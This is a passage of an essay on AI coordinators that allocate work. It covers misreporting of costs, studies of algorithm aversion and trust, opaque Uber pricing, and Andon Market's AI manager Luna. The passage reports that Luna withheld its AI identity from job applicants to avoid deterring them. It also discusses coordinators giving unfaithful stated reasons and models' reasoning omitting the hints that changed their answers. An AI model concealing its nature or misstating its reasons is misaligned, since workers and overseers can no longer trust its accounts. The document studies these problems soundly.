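| 1, 3 | 2 | 9 | 6 | 5 | 9 |
| 3 | 1, 2 | 7 | 4 | 9 | 9 |
| 2, 3 | 1 | 10 | 7 | 4 | 10 |

The coordinator gives Ana tasks 1 and 2. Her true load falls from 6 to 5, while Ben's rises from 5 to 7. Any report above 5 for task 3 would have had the same effect. Ana might even think the lie was justified, since her maximin share is a load of 5 and the honest allocation gave her 6.

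Ben can do the same. If he reports a cost of 10 for every task and Ana is honest, the coordinator gives every task to Ana, because her total of 9 is less than the cost of giving Ben even one. If both exaggerate, the result depends on who exaggerates more. In a larger team, the honest members would end up with the work.

### What truthful-reporting mechanisms can do

Economists have designed allocation rules under which nobody can gain by misreporting their costs. The best-known ones use payments. In one such rule, the coordinator gives each task to the worker who reports the lower cost for it and pays that worker the amount the other worker reported. If both report honestly, Ana gets all three tasks and receives 4 + 5 + 7 = 16 for work that costs her 9.

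She cannot do better by lying. If she reports 6 for task 3, she still gets the task and the payment of 7. If she reports 8, Ben gets it, and she loses a payment of 7 for a task that would have cost her only 4. Ben has no reason to understate his costs either. To win task 3, he would have to report less than 4, and he would then receive 4 for work that costs him 7.

This mechanism has several drawbacks for an employer. It requires a separate payment for each task, which does not suit a fixed salary, and the payments here are well above Ana's costs. It also gives Ana all the work. And it can fail if people collude, since Ben could report 10 for every task without losing anything, which would raise Ana's pay to 30, and she could share the extra with him.

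Payments cannot make people honest under the rule that minimises the heavier load. To see why, suppose that Dana, whose costs for the three tasks are 1, 3 and 1, might be working in Ana's place. Ben's costs are the same as before. If everyone is honest, the rule gives Ana tasks 1 and 3, but it would give Dana tasks 2 and 3, leaving her and Ben with a load of 4 each.

Doing task 2 instead of task 1 costs Ana 1 extra unit and Dana 2. Dana gets tasks 2 and 3 if she reports her own costs, but would get tasks 1 and 3 if she reported Ana's. To keep her honest, the coordinator must pay at least 2 more for tasks 2 and 3 than for tasks 1 and 3. To keep Ana from reporting Dana's costs, it must pay at most 1 more. No pay scale meets both conditions, and the coordinator cannot set a different scale for each woman because it has only their reports to tell them apart.

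Some methods prevent lying without payments, but they use less information about how heavy each task is for each worker. A manager could decide in advance that Ben does one task of his choice and Ana does the other two. Ben would choose task 1, giving him a load of 4 and Ana a load of 7, and neither could gain by lying. However, another allocation would have reduced the heavier load from 7 to 6. Workers also can't gain by lying when tasks are assigned by drawing lots, because that method ignores how heavy the tasks are for them.

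Guggenberger, Lämmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Task delegation from AI to humans*, used principal-agent theory, which studies how to delegate work to someone with private information and interests of their own. After a literature review and interviews, they concluded that delegation from AI to people creates new tensions and calls for mechanisms beyond the theory's classical solutions.

Even a perfect mechanism would only make people report how much time and effort they believe a task takes them. It could not correct a worker who wrongly believes she is quick at a task.

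### When an AI passes items to a person

A coordinator with enough evidence of how people perform can avoid relying on self-reports. The most favourable results come from experiments in which an AI classifies some images itself and passes the others to a person.

In 2018, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues recruited 449 people online to classify 100 photographs, each with ten possible labels (*Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, 2019 working paper; journal version 2022). People working alone were right 71.7 percent of the time, and an image classifier, GoogLeNet Inception v3, was right 77.0 percent. People who could pass images to the classifier reached 74.0 percent, which was not significantly better than working alone. When the classifier passed images to people, accuracy rose to 87.0 percent.

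For each image, the AI scored how likely its best answer was to be correct, and it passed the image to a person if the score was below people's average accuracy. This rule required no information about that particular person. It worked because the scores were reliable. They averaged 76.9 percent, almost exactly the AI's actual accuracy. Only three of the 146 pairs of a person and the AI did worse than the AI alone.

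However, the 146 participants classified all 100 images, and the researchers later combined their answers with the AI's according to the rule, so the AI never actually passed any images to anyone. The experiment therefore shows how accurate such a division of work could be, but not how people respond when an AI passes them work.

A second experiment, with 453 people, examined why people were poor at delegating. Participants rated their certainty about each image from 1 to 4. One group was advised to pass on any image they rated below 4, and in another group those images were passed on automatically. Compared with a group that had no rule, the advice improved accuracy by 1.9 points, which was not statistically significant, and the automatic version by 2.7. Fügener and colleagues conclude that people were willing to delegate but could not judge their own ability well enough. In the group without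 a rule, people who kept an image were right 87 percent of the time when they were most certain and 43 percent when they were least certain. Such self-reports are informative, but a coordinator that took them at face value would make many mistakes.

In *Human-AI Collaboration*, Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment in which people received images that an AI had selected for them. One model classified images, and another predicted whether a person would classify them correctly. The system passed an image on when its confidence in the person's answer was higher than its confidence in its own. The second model learned from the past answers of other online workers, so it represented the strengths of people in general rather than those of the 196 participants.

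Participants each classified 20 distorted images. Those who knew that the AI had selected their images classified 84.5 percent correctly, compared with 83.7 percent for those who received selected images without knowing it and 67.1 percent for those who received randomly chosen images. The AI would have classified 60 percent of the images it passed on correctly. Overall accuracy was 80.0 percent when the AI worked with people who knew about the delegation, and 75.8 percent when it worked alone.

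People with selected images were also more satisfied. On a five-point scale, their average ratings were 3.65 if they knew about the selection and 3.62 if they did not, compared with 3.35 for the third group. They were also more confident in their ability. Hemmer and colleagues argue that this confidence improved both performance and satisfaction. But they measured it after the task, so participants may have felt more able because they had received images that people find easier. The two groups with selected images had similar results, which suggests that the work itself mattered more than knowing that an AI had chosen it.

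Both experiments are from before 2025 and used classifiers far weaker than current ones, so the size of the gains may not carry over. Later research has also studied the reverse arrangement, in which people pass work to an AI. *Enhancing AI Use* reports that people allocated tasks better when they saw both how certain the AI was about an item and, afterwards, whether it had been right. The paper also warns that either kind of information alone could be useless or even harmful.

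Dividing work among colleagues is harder than deciding whether to pass an image to a person. In these experiments, the AI handled whatever images the person did not, so no colleague had to do extra work. Among colleagues, if a coordinator spares Ana a task, Ben has to do it. Images also have correct answers, and people can classify many of them in an hour, so evidence about who is good at what accumulates quickly. In Peru, the cases that analysts completed took an average of 86 days to process, so a coordinator that learns from results would have had few to use before the end of the year.

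## How people judge the coordinator's competence

Workers usually cannot tell which of a coordinator's costs are right and which are missing or out of date, so they have to infer its competence from what they can observe. A picker may have seen the system described as an AI on her screen, heard a colleague from another site complain about it, and formed her own opinion on whether software can divide up work sensibly. After a few shifts, she also knows how often the goods were where her list placed them and how many of her rounds ran late.

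Psychologists have studied such judgements mainly by asking people to choose between forecasts or to revise an estimate after receiving advice. Two sets of experiments from before 2025 seem to conflict. One found that people who have seen an algorithm make mistakes often prefer a less accurate human (algorithm aversion). The other found that people give the same advice more weight if they think it comes from an algorithm (algorithm appreciation).

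### Labels and reputation

People who know almost nothing about an algorithm often give it the benefit of the doubt. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph and let them revise the guess after seeing advice. The advice was always 163 pounds, one pound too low. Some people read that an algorithm had calculated this figure, and others that it was the average guess of people in an earlier experiment.

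The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the advice:

weight on advice = (revised guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

Participants who thought the advice came from an algorithm gave it an average weight of 0.45, compared with 0.30 for the others. At a weight of 0.45, someone whose first guess was 20 pounds from the advice would move 9 pounds towards it, for example from 143 to 152. The gap was similar when people predicted how songs would rank in the charts (0.37 against 0.21) and how attractive, funny and enjoyable one stranger would find another (0.38 against 0.26). The 119 researchers who were asked to predict the results of the attraction experiment expected people to favour the human advice.

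Participants' appreciation of the algorithm was relative, since they still stayed closer to their own first guesses than to the advice. In a later experiment, Logg and colleagues told people that the algorithm's figure combined 314 people's estimates, which was a good reason to adopt it outright. People gave it an average weight of only 0.34, meaning that they moved about a third of the way from their first guess to the algorithm's figure.

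*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) cites several experiments in which people relied more on a system if they had read that it was accurate or seen it perform accurately. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, measured 240 people's general propensity to trust automation on a five-point scale. Before participants had seen an AI do anything, each extra point on the scale was associated with an estimate of its accuracy that was 8.4 percentage points higher. It is less clear whether this propensity affects what people do, because earlier studies cited in *Adjust for Trust* (2025) found that it did not predict reliance on AI.

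### Visible mistakes

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, studied how people respond to seeing an algorithm's results. In their first experiment, 361 people played admissions officers and used application data to forecast how well real business students had done. A statistical model made forecasts from the same data. Before the main task, some participants saw the model's results for 15 applicants, some made 15 forecasts and saw their own results, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus for ten more applicants.

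Participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it. Average confidence in the model was 2.49 out of 5 among those who had seen only its results and 3.04 among those who had seen no results. The pattern recurred with 354 people who chose between the model and another participant. It also appeared in a different task, ranking US states by number of airline passengers, with 410 people and then with 1,036 in a replication.

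The model was always the better choice, because people's forecasts had more error than the model's: 15 to 29 percent more in forecasts about students and 90 to 97 percent more in forecasts about airline passengers. Of the 741 participants who saw both sets of results, 83 percent saw the model do better. Those participants were still less likely to choose the model than people who had not seen it perform, although this difference was not statistically significant in the smaller airline study.

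Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake. Their data also suggest that some of the lost confidence was justified. In the first experiment, participants with no experience of either method thought that 47 percent of the model's forecasts would be within 5 percentiles of the truth. Those who had seen only the model's results estimated 28 percent. Judging from the bonus figures, the true rate was about 18 percent, so seeing the model fail had made people more realistic about it. But the same participants still overrated their own forecasts, expecting 33 percent to be that close when the true rate for participants was about 14 percent.

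Overconfidence explains only part of this preference, because most people who were equally confident in the model and the human still chose the human. Participants also thought people were better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. Someone who believes this will expect a colleague to correct an error but a program to keep making it. The belief was reasonable for a fixed statistical formula, but it may be wrong for a coordinator that updates its cost table every night.

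Participants saw the right answer after each forecast, but workers rarely get such clear feedback. Workers may therefore lose trust in a coordinator over small visible faults, such as missing goods, while still trusting one with large hidden faults.

### Conditions that favour aversion or appreciation

The two findings are compatible, because the participants in *Algorithm appreciation* had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. Logg and colleagues reran the airline task with 403 people and showed them no earlier results. The algorithm was chosen by 88 percent of participants when the alternative was another participant's forecast, and by 66 percent when it was their own. People therefore favour algorithms most when they have seen no errors and are not comparing the algorithm with themselves.

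People's own expertise also affects how much weight they give to advice. Logg and colleagues gave the same forecasting questions to 70 US national security professionals and 301 members of the public. The professionals gave little weight to advice from any source, and with algorithmic advice they were less accurate than the public. Nurses and pickers know their own work well, so they may react to an allocation more like the professionals did.

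*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a more recent comparison, found no such difference. People from the US Military Academy at West Point failed to follow correct algorithmic advice 44.4 percent of the time, and the general public failed to do so 45.1 percent of the time. The paper notes that some participants may have been confident in their first answer, so these rates do not measure distrust alone.

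Results also depend on what researchers ask people to do. Earlier studies found that feedback on results had opposite effects in two kinds of forecasting. *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic* (2025) traces this to the method, because participants chose between forecasts in one group of studies and took advice in the other. When the researchers used the choice method for both kinds of forecasting, the difference disappeared. Guidance on how accurate the algorithmic and human forecasts were could also eliminate the effects of feedback. Receiving an allocation differs from both methods because the worker neither chooses a source nor adjusts a number.

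#### The kind of task

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis of 163 studies with 82,078 participants, found that people preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations where it seemed more capable than humans and the task did not seem to need personalization. Where either condition was missing, they preferred humans by 0.50. The preference for AI was stronger in people's stated attitudes than in their behaviour, so a staff survey might overstate how much people trust a coordinator. According to MIT Sloan, a group of raters, not the participants, judged how capable AI seemed in each context and how much personalization the context needed. The result is therefore better evidence of which kinds of task go with aversion to AI than of what the participants were thinking.

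In a second meta-analysis, covering 76,142 people, Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) found mild average aversion among consumers, at 0.21 standard deviations. They describe this aversion as strongly dependent on context, changing fast, and often a product of how researchers study it.

Consistent with this, Dietvorst and colleagues' participants thought people were better than the model at treating each student individually, but not each state. Allocating work can resemble either task. Sharing out 400 parcels seems like a calculation, but deciding who works on Christmas Day seems to require knowing who has small children. People might therefore resist the same software much more when it assigns holiday shifts than when it divides parcels. This prediction comes from studies of other decisions, and the meta-analyses do not test it on work allocation.

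### How beliefs change with experience

In an experiment by Biswas and colleagues, 240 participants worked with a simulated AI on three tasks: finding grammatical errors, planning a trip and answering questions about pictures. Each task had ten rounds. In each, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, saw the correct answer, and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time. The AI was right 30 percent of the time on grammar, 60 percent on travel and 90 percent on pictures.

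People changed their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as much as they should have under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence. They were more likely to hand a question to the AI if they thought it was accurate, and less likely if they were confident in their own ability.

A simple model based on this result can follow a picker through five allocations. Suppose she starts out expecting 75 percent of allocations to be good, and holds this view as firmly as if she had already seen four, three of them good. If *m* is the Bayesian estimate before allocation *t*, and *x* is 1 for a good allocation and 0 for a bad one, the full Bayesian step is

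(*x* − *m*) / (4 + *t*)

The picker moves half that far. The table compares a bad allocation before four good ones with a bad allocation after four good ones. The numbers are illustrative, except for the half-size step, which comes from the experiment.

| After allocation | First one bad: full Bayesian estimate | First one bad: picker's estimate | Last one bad: full Bayesian estimate | Last one bad: picker's estimate |
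|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 75.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| 1 | 60.0% | 67.5% | 80.0% | 77.5% |
| 2 | 66.7% | 70.8% | 83.3% | 79.2% |
| 3 | 71.4% | 73.2% | 85.7% | 80.4% |
| 4 | 75.0% | 75.0% | 87.5% | 81.3% |
| 5 | 77.8% | 76.4% | 77.8% | 76.4% |

An early error lowers the picker's estimate by 7.5 points, which takes three good allocations to reverse. A late error lowers it by only 4.9 points because she has more evidence by then. Her estimate ends at 76.4 percent in both cases.

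#### Early and late errors

The order in which people see a system's successes and mistakes can affect how much they trust it. *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (2020) compared people who saw mistakes first with people who saw successes first. Among participants who knew the subject, early mistakes left trust low, and only 8 of 27 described even a slight increase later. Early successes let participants build up trust, so they did not give up on the system when it later made mistakes. The order made no such difference to people without background knowledge, who were presumably less able to spot the mistakes.

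The model does not capture this because it weights every result equally in the end. Someone who already thinks a system is poor may dismiss its later successes as luck. Biswas and colleagues placed the AI's errors at random within each task, so their experiment does not show how much order matters. If workers react as the knowledgeable participants did in 2020, an employer has good reason to fix obvious faults in the records before a coordinator's first week.

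The slow updating that Biswas and colleagues found can be consistent with algorithm aversion, because the two findings rest on different comparisons. Dietvorst and colleagues compared reactions to an algorithm's errors with reactions to a human's, while Biswas and colleagues compared people's updating with Bayes' rule. People could be harsher on machines than on colleagues and still update more slowly than Bayes' rule prescribes. The estimate of one half also covers successes and failures together, so failures may well have had more influence than successes. An earlier study, *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021), found that trust generally grew as people saw accurate results but dropped after they relied on the AI and it did worse than they had.

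#### From one task to another

Trust also carries over from one task to the next. For every extra 10 points in participants' estimates at the end of one task, their starting estimates for the next were about 3 points higher. Five good allocations would have left the picker's estimate at 81.9 percent instead of 76.4. If the coordinator then began to schedule her holidays, her starting estimate for that task would be less than 2 points higher as a result.

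Part of this link could come from people who give high ratings to everything, but experience itself also seems to have carried over. The order of the tasks was random, and in an analysis that left out people's earlier estimates, the AI's real accuracy on one task predicted their starting estimates for the next.

Biswas and colleagues count any carry-over as irrational, since the tasks were unrelated. That standard is too strict for a coordinator whose functions share data. If wrong shelf locations and wrong time estimates both come from an outdated stock record, a picker who finds the first has good reason to suspect the second. Carry-over between unrelated algorithms is harder to justify. Biswas and colleagues cite research by Richardson and others in which one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use unrelated ones.

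#### Recovery

Trust can recover even while errors continue. In *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024), participants rated a robot that helped people bathe as less reliable and competent when it first made mistakes, but their ratings returned almost to the original level while the mistakes continued. The researchers could not identify why the ratings recovered, but suggest that participants may have considered the errors minor.

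Later work is less encouraging about corrections. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 people planned a semester's courses in a simulation with a human advisor. In some versions, the advisor overlooked an invalid choice, which either the advisor or an AI assistant then corrected. Every participant received a valid schedule, but those who had seen an error trusted the advisor less and were less willing to use the advisor again. Trust in the AI did not rise when it made the correction.

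In that experiment, a human made the mistakes. If the same holds for coordinators, staff may think less of the software even when a ward manager fixes a faulty roster before anyone works a shift. But workers can at least see whether a coordinator improves, because a nurse who has to work the roster gets new evidence every month, while someone who gives up on an adviser never sees it improve.

### Assuming the coordinator knows too much

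People often expect too much of algorithms at first. In the larger airline study by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants who had seen no results expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it ranked only 6 exactly right. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025), reviewing earlier research, reports that people often assume algorithms perform almost perfectly.

A worker who expects this much may not give the coordinator information it needs. Suppose Ana hurts her back, so that task 3 is now a load of 8 for her instead of 4. She doesn't report it because she assumes the system can detect the injury from her slower rounds, or that the clinic has passed the information on. But the coordinator still uses the old figure and gives her tasks 1 and 3 to keep the heavier of the two loads as small as possible. Her true load is 10 and Ben's is 5. If she had reported the injury,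 the coordinator would have given her tasks 1 and 2 and Ben task 3, for loads of 5 and 7.

She may also misread the result. If she thinks the coordinator knew about her back, she may see getting task 3 as indifference and conclude that complaining is pointless.

The advice experiments show that people overestimate algorithms, but not that this makes them withhold information. Participants in the studies by Dietvorst, Logg, Biswas and their colleagues could choose a source or adjust a number, but they could not tell the algorithm anything. The claim that workers withhold information from a coordinator because they overestimate it is therefore an inference. Ana might have other reasons for silence, such as not wanting her employer to have a record of her injury.

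### Assuming the coordinator knows too little

Underestimating the coordinator leads people to reject good allocations. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) summarises research in which people thought algorithms ignored individual circumstances. A worker who believes this will tend to take any surprising allocation as proof that the coordinator has missed something.

Suppose Ana is healthy again and has tasks 1 and 3, while Ben has task 2. She wrongly assumes that Ben finds each task as easy as she does, so she thinks their loads are 6 and 3. To her, moving task 1 to Ben would seem to even out the loads at 4 and 5. But Ben's real load would be 9, because task 1 is a load of 4 for him and task 2 is a load of 5. If Ana believed that the coordinator knew accurately how hard Ben finds each task and was trying to keep the heavier load down, she could have worked out from the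 allocation that he finds these tasks harder than she does.

Forecasting studies provide good evidence that people reject judgements better than their own. The closest evidence on allocation is an image-classification experiment by Hemmer and colleagues, in which knowing about the AI's role made little difference to satisfaction. But those participants had no colleague whose workload they could misjudge. Workers may also be right to doubt a coordinator, as an analyst would have been to doubt the algorithm at Peru's environmental agency.

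An employer who tries to reduce one of these mistakes can easily encourage the other. Telling staff that the coordinator is very sophisticated might persuade Ana that it has considered Ben's timings, but it also gives her less reason to mention her back. It would be more useful to tell her that the coordinator has timings for both of them but no information about injuries.

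## Whether people believe the coordinator is honest

A worker may suspect that the coordinator is misleading her rather than making mistakes. For example, a picker who keeps getting the heavy boxes might not believe the message on her scanner saying that the software divides rounds evenly. A coordinator can be dishonest about an allocation in five ways, each of which takes different evidence to expose.

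| Failure of honesty | Example | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | A message informs a nurse that nobody else was free on Saturday, but two colleagues were. | The colleagues' availability |
| Omission | A picker's screen shows that her list has the fewest items, but not that it has the heaviest boxes. | The weights on everyone's lists |
| Undisclosed objective | A courier company describes its app as matching riders to deliveries, without mentioning that it favours riders who accept low pay. | A comparison of the offers many riders receive |
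| Stated reason that did not drive the decision | A screen attributes a clerk's difficult file to his experience, but the software picked him because his name came first. | A rerun of the allocation with his experience changed |
| Concealed machine identity | "Sam from scheduling" texts a nurse about her shifts, but Sam is a program. | A direct question, if the program answers truthfully |

An honest mistake can look like a lie. If Ben's figures are out of date, a message quoting them to Ana is wrong even though nobody meant to deceive her. A stated reason can also be accurate but misleading. The clerk in the table may well be experienced, but he would have received the file even if he weren't.

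### The assumption that the coordinator tells the truth

Zahedi and colleagues assume that the AI Task Allocator is truthful. When a worker questions an allocation, it answers using everyone's true costs. Workers in the model may suspect "inadvertent errors but not deliberate misallocation", so correct figures should resolve any disagreement.

People who don't assume the coordinator is honest can't tell correct figures from invented ones. Suppose the coordinator gives Ana tasks 1 and 3 and Ben task 2, and she asks why Ben can't do task 1 as well. The answer on her screen is that this would give him a load of 9, because the two tasks are loads of 4 and 5 for him. If those figures are correct, any other allocation would leave one of them with a load of at least 6, which is Ana's current load.

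Suppose Ben really finds the tasks much easier, with loads of 2 and 3, and someone has configured the software to favour him. An honest coordinator trying to keep the heavier load down would give him both tasks, for a load of 5, and leave Ana with a load of 4. The dishonest one keeps Ana at 6 and displays the same answer as before, and she can check her own load but not the 9.

How far the answer should reassure her depends on how likely she thinks a false one is. Let *q* be the probability, in her view before she asks, that Ben's loads really are 4 and 5. Let *d* be the probability that the coordinator would give this answer if they were not. Assuming that it always gives the answer when it is true, her new probability should be

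*q* / (*q* + (1 − *q*)*d*)

If *q* is 50 percent and she rules out deception (*d* = 0), the answer makes her certain. If she thinks the coordinator would lie one time in five, she should be 83 percent sure. If it would give the same answer whatever Ben's loads were, she should stay at 50 percent, because the explanation gives her no information.

She could ask Ben, but he has a reason to confirm the higher figures. In the 2020 version by Zahedi and colleagues, the coordinator's explanations also reveal as little as possible about colleagues' costs, which protects Ben's privacy but gives Ana less to compare with what she has seen of his work. The experiments on these explanations do not settle how workers would react if they suspected the allocation was rigged, because participants were playing roles such as a sous-chef and had no particular reason to suspect this.

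### How people react to dishonest machines

People may start out believing that machines are honest. *The automation of leadership functions* (Höddinghaus, Sondern and Hertel, 2021) found, in an experiment with written scenarios, that people rated automated leaders higher than human ones on integrity but lower on benevolence. A warehouse picker with similar views would expect the software to apply its rules without favouritism, but not to care whether the work hurt her back. Because participants only read about the leaders, the experiment cannot show how long people would keep believing that a real coordinator was honest if it had an undisclosed objective.

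Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018), in *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, asked whether people would accept deception that helped a team. Their 147 online participants considered two teammates searching a building for victims after an earthquake. Of these, 49 imagined misleading a human teammate, 50 judged a robot that misled a human, and 48 imagined misleading a robot. They rated several kinds of behaviour on a five-point scale:

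- sending a false report that an area was clear, to steer the teammate elsewhere
- explaining a strange route by claiming that one door was blocked, because the true explanation involved several other blockages
- blocking the teammate's path so that they would have to unlock a door the other wanted to use

Some people favoured misleading a teammate and others opposed it, and it made little difference whether a human or a robot was misleading a person. People were more receptive to the lie about the door than to the false report. They were less supportive of the lie and of blocking the path if the teammate was likely to find out, although those who imagined misleading a robot remained fairly favourable.

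Participants were much more tolerant of an accurate explanation that had played no part in the decision. When a human teammate gave it, only 15 percent objected and more than half approved. Approval was about 10 percentage points higher when a robot gave it. People may therefore see little wrong with a stated reason that did not affect the decision, as long as it is true and helps them understand.

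However, nobody in the experiment was the person being misled, and both teammates wanted to find the victims. Employers and workers do not always share a goal. If the clerk learned that his experience had nothing to do with the difficult file, he might wonder what else the software used to choose him.

A well-intentioned lie helps the team only if the machine is right about what the team needs. The book *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) warns that a faulty sensor or an overlooked factor could make such a lie harmful, and suggests that people might then judge the machine much more harshly than if it had made an unintentional mistake. The same could happen if a coordinator exaggerated a task's importance to get a worker to accept it, but relied on an outdated record of her back injury.

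Rogers, Webber and Howard (2023), in *Lying About Lying*, tested apologies after a robot's lie. In a simulation, 341 people online and 20 in person drove a friend to hospital. A robot assistant warned of police ahead and advised each driver to keep to the speed limit. On arrival, the drivers learned that there had been no police, and the robot gave one of several responses.

None of the responses fully restored trust. A bare "I'm sorry", with no admission of deception, worked best, possibly because people took the false warning for a technical fault. Among the responses that admitted the lie, an apology that explained the reason for it worked best. An employer could therefore regain workers' trust more easily by calling a deliberate misallocation a glitch than by admitting it. Zahedi and colleagues may be right to assume that people suspect errors but not deception, but an employer can exploit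 that weakness.

### Pay and dispatch at Uber

Uber's software allocates trips to drivers and sets their pay. In the UK, the company first kept a fixed 20 percent of each fare and later raised this to 25 percent. In early 2023, it introduced dynamic pricing in London, which sets the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately for each trip. The calculation uses place, time, the likelihood of cancellation and other factors that Uber does not disclose.

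Under the old system, a driver who received £15 after a 25 percent cut could work out that the passenger had paid £20. With dynamic pricing, the passenger might have paid £20 or £30. The app does not show drivers the fare, and Uber bars them from asking passengers about it. Since December 2024, drivers have been able to see Uber's average cut for the week, but not for each trip.

Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, analysed more than 1.5 million trips by 258 UK drivers between 2016 and 2024. In the year after dynamic pricing began, Uber's median cut was larger, and on some trips it took 50 percent. Average hourly pay fell in real terms, and most drivers earned less per hour, though a small number earned more. Drivers also spent more of their time waiting for work, and a trip's pay became harder to predict from its length and time of day. Kellogg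 College's *Kellogg Fellows’ research reveals problems with algorithmic pricing* adds that drivers earned less per minute on trips that cost the customer more.

Responding to earlier press reports of high cuts, an Uber spokesman said that they did not hold when averaged over a week and that the company's share had "remained stable for many years". The trip data suggest otherwise, at least for the year after the change. But the drivers volunteered through Worker Info Exchange, an organisation that campaigns for gig workers, so they may not be typical. Comparing pay before and after 2023 also cannot fully separate the effect of dynamic pricing from that of other changes, such as more drivers competing for the same passengers.

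Accurate figures can still leave out something important. Uber counts the time from accepting a trip to dropping off the passenger as work, while a UK employment tribunal also counted the time a driver spends logged in and available. Suppose a driver is available for five hours, spends three of them on trips and earns £60. Her hourly pay is £20 on Uber's definition but £12 on the tribunal's. An app that showed only the £20 figure would leave out the two hours she was available but not on a trip.

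The software's objective is much harder to establish. Uber does not pay drivers for waiting time, so having more of them available costs it nothing and gives passengers quicker service. Drivers' longer waits are consistent with that incentive, but they do not prove that Uber designed dispatch to produce them.

Individual drivers have even less evidence about whether the software is honest. In *The House Always Wins*, the law professor Veena Dubal describes an Uber driver called Domingo who was one trip short of the 96 he needed for a $100 bonus. In some weeks Uber offered bonuses to his friends but not to him. If a driver in his position waits a long time for the last trip, he cannot tell whether demand is low or the software is withholding trips so that Uber doesn't have to pay the bonus. The TUC, the federation of British trade unions, argues that such pay systems leave workers' incomes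 to "processes they cannot see, influence or meaningfully challenge".

### What Andon Market told applicants and staff

Andon Market, the AI-run shop, opened on 1 April 2026. Its agent, Luna, interviewed about 20 applicants in Google Meet calls of 5 to 15 minutes with its camera off, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). When one applicant remarked on the camera, Luna replied that it was an AI and had no face.

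An applicant who did not ask whether Luna was an AI might have finished the interview believing that the manager was human. Good Morning America quotes Andon Labs' website as acknowledging that Luna said it was an AI when asked but "didn't always lead with it". The founders said they observed the hiring without intervening. RetailWire's account is stronger than the website's, reporting that Luna refused to tell applicants unless they asked. It quotes Luna as saying that it left this out of job listings because it would "confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants". But applicants who would not want to work for an AI most need to know that Luna is one.

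Leaving candidates unsure whether an interviewer is human can also make the interview less useful to the employer. In Scientific American's *AI Recruiters Have Joined the Job Search. Who Are They Helping?*, Zahira Jaser, who researches organisational behaviour, argues that this uncertainty affects how candidates perform and can give recruiters an inaccurate picture of them.

In 13 experiments, Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*, found that people who disclosed using AI in their work were trusted less than those who did not. A ward manager who admits that software wrote the roster may therefore lose some of her staff's trust, which gives her a reason not to tell them. The experiments concerned people who used AI rather than an AI in charge of staff, so the effect could differ for a machine coordinator.

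Staff at Andon Market can now see which AI manages them, because a screen in the shop shows Luna's name and the model it runs on, as photographed in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026). It is less clear how much Luna decides on its own. In June, Fortune reported that Lukas Petersson, a founder of Andon Labs, described its AI-run businesses as having no human decision-makers. In August, the company announced in a post, reproduced in NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store*, that Luna had "decided to part ways with an employee" who was often late.

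Humans were much more involved in the decision to dismiss the employee than the announcement suggested. Luna had written an attendance policy but lost track of it, and the employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Andon Labs prompted Luna to look for its policies and consider whether the employee was still suitable. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Boss Fires Employee for Being Late 17 Out of 23 Shifts*, Luna first recommended a formal warning, and recommended dismissal only after it was asked to think more carefully about the employee's suitability. Human staff then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

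A full account of how Andon Labs came to dismiss the employee would include the AI Luna's role in the decision, the prompts that led to it and the people who approved it. Anyone contesting the dismissal would need to know all of this, because the problem might lie in the attendance record, Luna's judgement or the way staff worded their questions.

### Whether language models give their real reasons

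Luna can write a reason for any decision, but a language model generates its explanations as it does any other text, and they are not records of the calculation that produced the decision. An explanation may match what drove the choice or only sound plausible.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested whether models' written reasoning discloses what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39 percent.

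Newer models have replaced both, so these rates may not apply to a coordinator today. The questions also had correct answers, unlike most decisions about who should do what. But the experiment shows that a detailed and sensible account of a decision can leave out the factor that changed it, and that outsiders can detect this without access to the model's internals.

The same method would work for allocations. Suppose a model gives a difficult file to Omar and cites his experience as the reason. An investigator could rerun the request with only his experience changed. If Omar still gets the file every time, his experience was probably not the reason. If he loses it when only his name changes, the model used something that its explanation left out. Because a model can give different answers to the same request, the investigator would need to run each version many times.

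### Making honesty checkable

A published rule lets workers check their own cases if they can see the figures it uses. Any driver who knew the fare could do this with Uber's fixed percentage. A published objective, such as keeping the heaviest load as low as possible, would help Ana less because she would also need to know Ben's costs.

Publishing a rule does not ensure that the coordinator follows it. Petersson defended the dismissal at Andon Market by pointing to the shop's clearly stated attendance policy, but Luna had failed to enforce it for months. An employee who saw repeated lateness go unpunished could reasonably have concluded that the policy no longer applied.

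People can use logs to check whether practice matched the rule if the logs record the information the coordinator had at the time, its objective, the allocation it chose and any human changes. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, responds to a request for logs that separate human decisions from AI ones. It says that Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and turns to "the Board" when stuck. Readers cannot verify that description without the underlying records.

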